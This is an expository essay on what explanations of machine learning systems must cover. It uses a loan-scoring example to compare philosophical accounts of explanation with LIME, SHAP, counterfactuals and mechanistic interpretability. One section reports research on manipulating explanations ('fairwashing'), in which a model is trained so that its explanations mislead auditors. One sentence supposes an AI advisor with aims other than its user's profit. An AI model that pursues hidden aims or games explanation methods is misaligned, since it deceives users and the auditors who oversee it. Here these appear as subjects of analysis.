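# What an explanation of a machine learning system must cover: outputs, internal process, or training

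## The stages of a learned system and the main accounts of explanation

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out its rules. A programmer chooses a general form for the program, often a neural network (layers of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers), and a learning procedure adjusts those numbers until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. The resulting program can work very well, but no line of code accounts for a given output, so its builders need another way to explain what it does.

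Interest in explaining data-driven programs goes back at least to the 1990s, or to the 1970s if expert systems are counted (Sokol and Flach, 2021, *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*). The field is now called explainable AI. Some of its methods relate a program's outputs to its inputs, some describe the computation in between, and some examine the training that produced the program. Researchers and philosophers disagree about which of these an explanation has to contain.

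Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) complained in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that machine learning researchers had adopted the term "explanation" with little regard for what it means in law, philosophy and the social sciences. Philosophers of science had by then been arguing about explanation for seventy years. Their accounts are easier to compare using a specific example.

### From the loan records to the refusal

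In an invented example, a bank uses a neural network to screen applications for personal loans. It begins by collecting data on 200,000 past loans. Each record lists the borrower's income, debts, years in the current job and number of missed payments, and whether the borrower repaid. Even this step involves choices. The bank has no repayment records for people it turned away, so its data cover only applicants its former loan officers approved.

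The next stage is the training run, one execution of the learning procedure. The network's adjustable numbers, called weights, start at random values. The procedure feeds in a batch of records, measures how far the network's estimates are from what the borrowers did using a formula called the objective, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this many thousands of times. An engineer can make the random choices repeatable by setting a number called the seed, and can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. The bank's engineers pick the checkpoint that does best on records they had held back from training, and the weights stay fixed from then on.

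The trained network is the model. For example, someone with a middling income and three missed payments in the past two years applies for a loan. The model takes her entries as numbers and passes them through its layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming values x by its weights A, adds constants b, and applies a fixed function g. Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020) write this step as g(Ax + b) in *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*. The values that the units produce for this applicant are the activations. They are computed anew for each application, while the weights stay the same. The last layer outputs one number, 0.31, the estimated probability that she will not repay.

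The model produces only that score. The bank's rule is to refuse anyone who scores above 0.20, and other software applies the rule and sends the letter. The system is the model together with everything around it. If the cutoff had been 0.35, the same score from the same model would have got her the loan, so "why did the model give 0.31?" and "why did the bank refuse?" can have different answers.

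The applicant wants a local explanation, which covers a single output, while a regulator who suspects discrimination wants a global explanation, which covers the model's general behaviour. Mittelstadt and colleagues stress that a simplified picture that is accurate around one case can mislead elsewhere, so a local explanation can't simply be used as a global one. For example, missed payments may be the largest factor in this applicant's score but matter very little in the score of a self-employed applicant with heavy debts.

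### Three requests

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum, and what they cite to explain it the explanans. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) define the explanandum as a sentence describing the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. Most later writers use the terms more loosely, but the distinction is useful because one event can be described in many ways, and a new description can change what needs explaining.

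Tuckey and colleagues argue that when an image classifier labels an image "cat", the proper explanandum is that the system classified the image as one of a cat, not that the image shows a cat, although a user may ask "Why is this a cat?" It is easy to confuse the two kinds of question with loans as well. Explaining why a model scored an applicant at 0.31 requires facts about the model as well as her finances, whereas explaining why she is a bad risk requires facts about her finances. The question about her score would be fair even if she were certain to repay.

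Someone who asks the bank to explain the refusal may be asking why the model gave this output. The explanation must then account for an event, the model giving this applicant a score of 0.31 on this day. The person asking usually has an unspoken alternative in mind, such as a score below the cutoff. An answer might cite the applicant's three missed payments.

Or the person may want to know how the model computes the score. The explanandum is then the process that turns the entries on the form into the score, so mentioning the missed payments again helps little. An answer has to describe the steps in between, such as which units respond to missed payments and what the next layer combines them with. Two networks could both give this applicant 0.31 through different steps.

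The question may also be why the model came to compute the score that way. The fact to be explained is then that training produced weights that compute it this way rather than another, and an explanation would cite the old loan records, the training objective, and perhaps the random seed. This fact was settled before the applicant filled in her form. A person could know every weight in the network and still not know why training produced those weights.

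In practice, requests to explain different stages overlap. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a person affected by a decision asking what to do differently next time and "Am I being treated fairly?" The first question is mostly about inputs and outputs, but the second could lead to any stage, including the selection of the records. They also report a technical distinction between transparency of the whole model, of its components, and of its training algorithm.

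### What each account would cite

Hempel and Oppenheim held that to explain something is to derive it. The explanandum E must follow logically from the explanans, which contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ. The derivation must need the laws, and the explanans must be testable and true. Their opening example is a thermometer plunged into hot water, whose mercury first dips and then climbs. The laws of thermal expansion, with some facts about mercury and glass, entail both movements. To explain the refusal this way, one would list the entries on the form as conditions, add the arithmetic that the weights define and the rule about 0.20 as laws, and work out the result. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that an adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and this one could. But a statement about the weights in one bank's file is an odd candidate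 for a law, and philosophers have not agreed on what separates a law from a generalization that merely happens to be true.

Some valid derivations also fail to explain their conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the standard counterexamples. One can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow does not explain the height. A man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. The same problems arise with loan decisions. Given the score, the weights and the rest of the form, one may be able to calculate how many payments the applicant missed, but the score does not explain the missed payments. And if everyone with her entries who applies on a Tuesday is refused, "she applied on a Tuesday" can appear in a valid derivation of her refusal without helping to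 explain it.

Wesley Salmon tried to exclude such irrelevant facts with a theory of statistical relevance. Within a class A, a property C is relevant to an outcome B if and only if P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A). An explanation consists of the probability of B in A, a division of A into cells with different probabilities of B, and the cell the case belongs to. The cells must be ones that no further relevant property can split. Suppose the bank refuses 30 percent of all applicants and 80 percent of those with three or more missed payments, and the 80 percent stays the same on Tuesdays. Then missed payments are relevant, but Tuesdays are irrelevant within that group.

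Applied fully, though, the method gives a strange result for a model that always returns the same score for the same entries. One has to keep dividing until each cell holds only refusals or only approvals. Since the cells must also differ in probability, only two remain, one containing the combinations of entries that lead to refusal and the other containing the rest. A full description of those cells would state how the system treats every possible form. Statistics also do not settle what the causes are, since a chain of causes and a common cause can produce the same pattern of relevance. By 1984 Salmon had given up the purely statistical approach.

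In James Woodward's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation that affects E only through C. An explanation gives a generalization E = f(C) and the actual value of C, from which the actual value of E follows, and it must also show how E would have differed for other values of C. For the refusal, one would change three missed payments to none, leave the other entries alone and run the model again. If the score drops to 0.12, the missed payments made a difference.

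Such experiments are easy to run on a neural network, and they can change more than the form. A researcher can overwrite an activation partway through the calculation, or delete some of the old records and retrain the network. If the score changes, whatever was altered counts as a cause under Woodward's test, whether it belongs to the calculation or to training. According to *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, several philosophers have taken up this approach for machine learning, including Buijsman and, in a joint paper, Watson and Floridi.

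Carl Craver, William Bechtel and the other "new mechanists" want to know how a change in the input leads to a change in the output. On their view, an explanation describes the parts of a mechanism, what the parts do, and how their organization produces the behaviour. A clinical trial can establish that a drug cures a disease without revealing this mechanism. In the lending example, the new mechanists would describe the units and layers through which the three missed payments affect the score. One group of units might compare debts with income, and another might raise the score when the applicant has both missed payments and a short time in the job.

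They disagree about how much detail this takes. Craver regards Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch of a mechanism, because it left out how the channels in the cell membrane open and close. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The mechanist view also has followers in AI. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining a trained system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, include causal-mechanistic explanation in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the insides of neural networks.

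One can also explain a thing by what it is for. For example, the bank's cutoff is set at 0.20 to limit its losses. David Marr, who studied vision, made the goal of a computation a separate level of analysis, and the biologist Niko Tinbergen included function among his four questions about animal behaviour. A critic can restate many such explanations as ordinary causal ones. In this case, the managers' wish to limit losses led them to set the cutoff. This works less well inside the network, because nobody designed the individual units. A claim that one of them is "for" spotting overstretched borrowers therefore needs support other than anyone's intentions.

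Bas van Fraassen treats explanations as answers to why-questions, and doubts that any single relation between theory and fact makes something an explanation. A why-question has two parts that its wording often leaves out. One is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The other is the relevance relation, the sort of information that would count as an answer, which may be causes in one conversation and functions in another. "Why did the bank refuse her?" may mean why it refused her and not her neighbour, who earns the same and got a loan. The answer is then her missed payments. It may also mean why the bank refused her now, when it lent to her two years ago on the same record. The answer might then be that the bank has since trained a new model.

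Philip Kitcher and Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relevance relation. On his account, one could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the hour of a person's death by the positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can answer that current science rules this relation out. But then, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, the background science mostly determines what counts as an explanation, and his theory contributes rather little.

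### The accounts applied to a real network

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, applied several of these accounts to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue. Researchers had trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in clinical use its four-way grading agreed with expert assessments 90 percent of the time. To explain one classification by derivation, Erasmus and colleagues would list every weight, the architecture and the input values. To explain why the network is so often accurate, they used Hempel's later statistical model, in which the explanans makes the outcome probable but not certain, and cited the training procedure and the mammograms. When the explanandum changed from one output to a success rate, the explanans moved from the trained network and its input to the training. They also sketched causal and mechanistic explanations, mostly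 in terms of nodes and layers, though they allowed for a coarser description of inputs and outputs and a finer one of electronic circuits.

Their main conclusion is that complexity does not make a network any less explainable. A valid derivation with a million extra premises is still a valid derivation, and a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism. What suffers is understanding, which depends on the audience too. I̶n̶ 

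this sense a printout of every weight would help to explain the loan refusal, and the applicant would be none the wiser. Erasmus and colleagues accept that price. They give the name "interpretation" to the further job of turning such an explanation into one that people can follow.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replied that they had left out an influential account, unificationism. For unificationists such as Michael Friedman and Kitcher, the best explanations derive many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. Prasetya concludes that the mammogram network is not explainable on this account, because it does one narrow job and deriving its outputs takes a huge number of weights as premises. The argument allows an exception if the weights themselves follow from a smaller set of principles. The learning procedure is the natural candidate because it fits on a page, but deriving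 the weights from it would also require all 41,479 images and the random choices of the training run, so the set of premises would not be small.

A more general doubt is whether accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science suit machine learning. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* points out that philosophers developed these accounts mainly for concrete phenomena, while a neural network is also a mathematical object. The doubt seems weaker for the loan refusal, which is an event that harmed a particular person at a particular time, than for the function that the weights define.

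None of this settles how many stages an explanation has to cover. Sokol and Flach treat data, models and predictions as separate parts of a system, each of which may need explaining. Tuckey and colleagues fit almost everything into one scheme. In it, inputs, activations and weights count as data, the network at the moment of prediction is an entity, "person not eligible for credit" is a kind, and the training algorithm is one of the models, which they define as rules for how things of a kind behave. They mention the training data only as something one could add for completeness.

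Other writers would start with the training data. The philosophical accounts permit either choice. A derivation of the loan refusal can meet all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions using the application form and the weights, or using the form with the old loan records, the seed and the learning procedure in place of the weights. On Salmon's later theory, an explanation gives all or part of an event's causal history, which could go back only as far as the application form or as far as the first loan in the records. This leaves open which of the data, the training run, the weights, the activations, the output and the decision an adequate explanation must include.

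## The case for explaining outputs from inputs

The shortest explanation of the loan refusal would mention only the application form and the result. Some researchers consider that enough, since they think an explanation should identify the input features that made the difference to the output. One can find those features by changing the input and seeing what happens to the output, without looking at the model's weights.

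People may want to understand a decision that a model made about them, contest it, or find out what to change before they apply again. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people can do all of this even if they can see only the model's inputs and outputs. They also give practical reasons not to explain its internal workings. Even a small network they trained, with 40 units in its hidden layers, had 941 weights, far too many to explain to a layperson. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system.

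### People as black boxes

*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) tells the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. The bank tries to explain the score by showing her a diagram with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections, describing the training, and letting her watch the 100,000 numbers that represent her pass through the layers until 550 comes out. She still doesn't know whether the score was due to her income, late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

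Cappelen and Dever compare a neural network with a brain. People have long explained and justified their actions without knowing how their neurons compute anything, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that knowledge of internal computational structure is "unnecessary for explainability". They are tempted to add that such knowledge is irrelevant, in which case studying a network's internals would be the wrong way to make AI explainable.

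The weaker conclusion is easier to accept, because internal facts are at least sometimes relevant. A brain tumour, for example, can explain a change in someone's behaviour that none of her reasons accounts for. The comparison with people is also incomplete, since a person can usually state her reasons when asked, whereas SmartCredit only outputs a number. Cappelen and Dever admit that they give Lucie no procedure for getting a justification from it. Their own theory is about what the score means, which they explain by factors outside the network, including its causal history. So the argument supports not looking inside the network, but it doesn't show that the application form is the only other place to look.

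Forty years earlier, the philosopher Dennett (1981) described in *True Believers* three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player takes this stance when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because capturing it would lose the computer a rook.

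Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity really does have beliefs, so one can learn what a system believes by predicting its behaviour, whatever is inside it. This makes him a forerunner of the view that inputs and outputs are enough, though he was writing about belief, and the newer methods don't assume that a model is rational. He also saw that the easier stances can fail, since predicting what an alarm clock will do when someone pumps it full of liquid helium requires physics. Similarly, someone using the intentional stance would expect a loan model to refuse people who miss payments, but would not foresee the model also penalizing applicants for some accidental quirk in the old records. Finding such quirks requires experiments on the model.

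### A simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, turned such experiments into a general method called LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is to imitate the complicated model near one input with a model simple enough to read, called a surrogate. To explain how a classifier labelled an online post, for example, LIME works as follows:

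1. It represents the post as a list of ones, one for each word present.
2. It makes many altered copies by deleting random words, which turns some of the ones into zeros.
3. It runs each copy through the classifier and records the output.
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original post.
5. It fits a linear model with at most K words to the weighted results. The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

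Formally, if f is the classifier and x is the post, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimizes

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

Here z is an altered copy and z′ is its list of ones and zeros. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), so it shrinks as the distance D from the original grows, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The term Ω penalizes complexity, and in the text experiments it is infinite for any surrogate that uses more than K words.

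Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It got 94 percent of held-out posts right, which would have satisfied most engineers. But LIME showed that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. This example supports explaining outputs from inputs, since LIME revealed the fault without anyone examining the model's internals. However, Ribeiro and colleagues had to cite the training data to explain where the fault came from.

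"Why Should I Trust You?" describes two limits of its method. If a classifier calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the tone is everywhere in the picture. And if the classifier's behaviour is very irregular even close to the input being explained, no linear surrogate will fit. In that case, one can measure how badly the surrogate fits the altered copies of the input and show the user the result.

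Deleting a feature is also harder in a loan application than in a post. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that a loan model can only evaluate people with valid salaries, so measuring the effect of someone's salary means replacing it with another, and it is unclear which one to use. The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. If a program tests an image classifier by replacing parts of an image with plain grey, pixels that were already grey will seem to have no effect. If it blurs those parts instead, the classifier will seem to ignore colour.

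### Dividing the credit

A rival method is based on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the input features as the team and the change in the model's output as the winnings. They call each feature's share its SHAP value.

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a bank will approve a loan, using only income and savings. Its estimate for one applicant is 0.2 with neither feature known, 0.5 with only her income known, 0.3 with only her savings known, and 0.9 with both known. The two features together raise the estimate by 0.7, and the method must divide that increase between them. The amount each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders.

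| Order | Income adds | Savings add |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then savings | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Savings, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Income alone would raise the estimate by 0.3, and savings alone by 0.1. Together they raise it by 0.7. The method splits the extra 0.3 equally between them, so income gets 0.45 and savings get 0.25.

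For a set F of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features it is always 1/2. The number of sets doubles with every added feature and passes a million at 20, so in practice programs estimate the values from samples.

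The main argument for this formula is a uniqueness theorem. Lundberg and Lee consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, and they set three conditions. The numbers plus a baseline must equal the model's output (local accuracy). A missing feature must get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of which other features are present, its number must not fall (consistency). Only Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME's surrogate has the same additive form, but its weights are set by rule of thumb, so it can violate local accuracy or consistency. Lundberg and Lee derive weights that make the same fitting procedure yield Shapley values.

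### Two ways to leave a feature out

The theorem takes v as given, but v can be defined in more than one way. In the example, the estimate was 0.5 with income known and savings unknown. The model can't run without a savings figure, so someone has to supply one, or supply many and average the results. The figures can be drawn from all applicants, which breaks the correlation between savings and income, or only from applicants with a similar income, which keeps it. Researchers call the resulting Shapley values interventional in the first case and conditional, or observational, in the second. Lundberg and Lee defined their values conditionally, but to simplify the calculation they allowed the assumption that features are independent, which amounts to breaking the correlation.

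*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives a simple example of how much the credit each feature gets depends on whether the explanation keeps the correlation between features. A model takes two features, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. Suppose the two features are equal 90% of the time in the data, and both are 1 in the input being explained. The average output is 0.5 and the actual output is 1, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide. If the correlation is broken, the first feature gets all of it. If the correlation is kept, learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second feature gets 0.2 of that 0.5 even though the model never uses it.

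*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, says this choice is often the most consequential in the procedure and reports that researchers still disagree about it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend breaking the correlation in almost all cases, because keeping it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer to keep it in risk management, because breaking it means testing the model on unrealistic inputs. Some of these inputs may even be physically impossible, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes, and the model's outputs for them are extrapolations from little or no training data.

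Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that each side is right about a different question. Breaking the correlation between features shows what the model responds to, while keeping it shows which features carry information about the outcome. They trained a linear model to predict defaults using records from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley values that either break the correlation (interventional) or keep it, then reset the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because a feature's interventional value in a linear model is its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is almost exactly the change in the prediction that the test measures. But a refused applicant wants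 to know roughly the same thing, which is how much the predicted risk would change if a feature were different.

A test with genetic data gave the opposite result. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional values identified more of the 40. A biologist in this position is interested in the genes rather than the model, which may have relied on one gene and ignored another closely correlated with it.

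Giving credit to an unused feature can sometimes be useful for studying a model too. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. The conditional method gave some of the credit to body mass index, although the model had no access to it. If the missing feature were race, a regulator might want to know that the model was tracking it through other features. Whether this makes race an "input" to the model is still disputed, in what *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the indirect influence debate. For explaining why the model gave a particular output, the interventional method seems better, because changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its output.

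### The nearest approved application

A counterfactual explanation avoids dividing credit at all. It describes a slightly different input that would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who earns £30,000, whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her that with £45,000 she would have got it. The philosopher David Lewis analysed such statements in terms of the closest possible world in which the "if" part is true, and the method is a search for that world, or something near it. It looks for the altered input x′ that solves

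min over x′, max over λ, of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the actual input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two inputs. The search raises λ, the penalty for missing the target, until f(x′) is close enough to y′. For d, they suggest adding up the changes to all the features after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies in the data. A distance of this kind tends to change a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

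"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests several distance measures on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One Black student, with an average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, had a prediction well below the mean, and the paper searches for the smallest change that would raise it to the mean. With plain squared distance and race restricted to its two recorded values, the search returned a white student with an exam score of 28.9 and an impossible grade average of 5.3. When each feature was scaled by its spread, it returned a white student with an average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4. The advice therefore depends on the distance measure, which a person chooses.

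The law school example also reveals discrimination, since the network would have predicted better grades for the Black students if they had been white. But Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual leaving race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. They think large-scale statistics are a better way to find systematic bias than explanations of single decisions.

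Another weakness is that the nearest alternative may be useless. The loan applicant with three missed payments can't go back and make them. The proposed remedy is to offer several different counterfactuals, in the hope that she can act on at least one. Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME because they don't require an approximation. As Mittelstadt and colleagues observe, running the model on the alternative gives the exact result.

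### The right outputs for the wrong reasons

Suppose a loan model uses applicants' postcodes and ignores their incomes, in a town where the two are closely correlated. A surrogate that uses only income could then reproduce nearly all of the model's decisions. It would have behavioural faithfulness, meaning that it yields the same outputs as the model, but not explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps in the explanation to match the steps the model computes. A regulator who trusted the surrogate would not learn that the model uses postcodes. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat computer scientist Zachary Lipton's warning about this sort of error, in which an explanation attributes a decision to an irrelevant feature, or to an acceptable one in place of a legally protected one.

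They compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows where the model fails can use it safely, but someone who has just been denied a loan doesn't know where the surrogate fails.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining black boxes is likely to prolong bad practices and could do great harm, and that people in fields such as criminal justice and healthcare should instead build models that are interpretable from the start. Lundberg and Lee would agree that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but they developed their method because complex models are often more accurate. Rudin's advice is for people still choosing a model, and it does little for an applicant already refused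 on the basis of an existing black box's output.

Defenders can reply that the postcode case calls for more experiments of the same kind. If someone changes the postcode and holds the income fixed, the surrogate's predictions will be wrong. This reply is fair if somebody thinks to run the test, but such experiments can't distinguish two models that behave alike on every input and compute their outputs differently. Whether that difference matters is the main disagreement with people who study internals. Good performance alone is even weaker evidence of how a model computes its outputs. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) compared classifiers that measured distance between data points differently, and concluded that their explanations may not be interchangeable even when the classifiers perform about equally well.

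Another reply is to lower the standard. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, say that an explanation succeeds if it gives the listener a picture of the system that further behaviour doesn't contradict. They consider faithfulness helpful but not necessary, since people accept explanations from one another without a guarantee of correctness. Society or regulators must decide how long to look for contradictions.

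This definition fits the input-output view well, but their later findings do not. They tested a wide range of methods for completeness, meaning whether an explanation includes every part of the causal story people look for. In their example, a self-driving car crashes because of a hidden bump in the road and because dirt on its camera made it mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign. People want to know about the dirt and the bump, but also about how the car's software represented the sign. Every method they tested left out at least one part of such a story, and listeners may fill the gap with a wrong guess.

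### Explanations altered on purpose

Attributions can also change when the output doesn't. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues demonstrated this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). They made changes to images that a person can hardly see and that left the network's output about the same, but the explanation, a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered, changed completely. They could choose what the new map looked like, and in one case they made it show the words "this explanation was manipulated".

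Someone can also tamper with the model instead of the input. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that a person who controls the training can manipulate explanations arbitrarily. Realistic inputs fill only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. That person can keep the model's outputs on the surface the same and still freely choose how they change in directions that lead away from it. Many explanation methods measure how the output responds to small changes in every direction, so their results reflect those choices. A dishonest lender could in principle make its explanations look fairer without treating any real applicant differently. Methods that break correlations seem vulnerable to a similar trick, because they also query the model on combinations that no real applicant would submit.

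Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the geometry of the network's function. They derived a limit on how far an explanation can shift and used it to propose ways of making explanations more robust. Another reply is that an explanation may still be accurate when it changes. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) criticizes the usual tests for assuming that a model treats two inputs as similar whenever they look alike or are numerically close. A model can give two nearly identical photographs the same label but respond quite differently to a further small change in each, and an accurate explanation should reflect that difference. This reply answers the objection about altered images better than the one about a lender who has trained the model to produce misleading explanations.

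### Predicting the next answer

An explanation meant to relate outputs to inputs should help people predict what the model will do with a new input, a property researchers call simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes the original tests, in which people predicted a model's output first without an explanation and then with one. Later versions replaced the people with a second model.

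Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, ran a test of this kind on three language models with seven or eight billion weights. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and an attribution method picked out the parts of the passage that had influenced the answer most. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted how that model would answer a different question about the same passage. GPT-5-mini always saw the passage and the original answer, and it made its prediction both with and without the explanation. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

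Naming the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Naming the most influential words made almost no difference, with changes between −1.1 and +0.6 points. Rewriting the evidence in more fluent prose gained only about 2 points. The largest gains, 18 to 24 points, came from the step-by-step reasoning that the models wrote before answering.

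These gains are real, but it is hard to say how much of them comes from knowledge of the model. When Hong and Roth used one model's written reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the average gain was still 18 points, compared with 24 for the model that wrote it. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from information about the passage and the task. They don't report the same test for the highlighted sentences, which could have helped in the same way.

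A language model may also be a poor stand-in for a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such predictors can bypass the explanation, in which case their scores are weak evidence of how well it communicates. The poor result for single words is still a problem for LIME, which explains text classifiers with short lists of words. Such a list may be more useful when the model sorts newsgroup posts, where one word like "Posting" can decide the label, than when it answers questions about a passage.

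## The case for explaining the internal computation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want an explanation that can distinguish between two models with identical outputs, and they doubt that experiments can test enough inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there are too many possible inputs for an explanation of behaviour to cover them all. It has to leave out many inputs or group them together, so it will probably fail on inputs unlike those tested.

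Proponents of explaining the internal computation also want better grounds for trusting a model than its past record. A user might follow an AI system's stock tip because its earlier tips made money. That record is weak evidence if the system has some aim other than her profit, and she would do better to see the reasons behind the tip.

An engineer can read every weight in a network and reproduce every activation exactly. A complete list of the arithmetic for one loan applicant is a formal proof that the model outputs 0.31. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call such a list the straightforward explanation and consider it a poor one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want an explanation of the algorithm that the arithmetic carries out, in terms of the features the network learned during training.

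### Four conditions

Under one definition, a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the trained network, so it leaves out the bank's cutoff of 0.20. For a language model, it leaves out the procedure that picks each next word from the model's probabilities and any tools the system uses. An explanation based on reading the system's written reasoning is not model-level either.

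An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen, they have given a chain of causes but not an ontic explanation, because there is no aether. This condition also excludes simplifications that help people predict a network's behavior but correspond to nothing inside it. A LIME surrogate for the loan model seems to fail the condition, since its coefficients come from the fitting procedure and are not parts of the network.

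A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the process from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes correlations, such as predicting ice cream sales from shark attacks, and explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood. Citing a law isn't enough either. "All metals expand when heated" doesn't qualify as an explanation of why a rod grew longer, because it leaves out how the rod's atoms vibrate harder and move apart.

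Finally, a falsifiable explanation makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. The claim that certain units detect overstretched borrowers must imply something testable, such as how the scores will change if someone disables those units.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi exclude these explanations to mark out one kind of research, and they expect other kinds to be useful too.

Their standard of success is explanatory faithfulness. Suppose an explanation E is an algorithm precise enough to run, and it gives values sᵢ for layer i, where the model M computes activations xᵢ. E is explanatorily faithful to M over a set of inputs D to the extent that sᵢ matches xᵢ at every layer. In the town where postcodes track incomes, a surrogate that used only income would match the model's final output but not its activations in the earlier layers, where the model processes the postcode.

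Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that someone must choose both how precisely an explanation has to match the network and how to measure that precision. Their definition also covers only the inputs in D, so an explanation can be faithful on all of last year's applications and fail on next year's. They found the same weakness in explanations of behaviour. A correct mechanism gives some reason to expect the match to continue, but only a test on new inputs can confirm that it does.

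### What an activation represents

An explanation of the internal computation includes claims such as "these units represent heavy debt". For such claims, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three tests that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023. In these tests, h(x) is the pattern of activations for input x, and Z is the property it supposedly represents.

The information test checks whether h(x) carries information about Z. Researchers usually do this by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from the activations. In the loan model, a probe might learn to predict from a group of units whether an applicant has heavy debts. This test is weak on its own because the units receive the debt figure from the form and may pass it on to layers that don't use it.

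The use test checks whether the model relies on that information. If it does, the model should get worse at its task when researchers remove the information from the activations. The loan model's estimates of who will repay, for example, should become less accurate.

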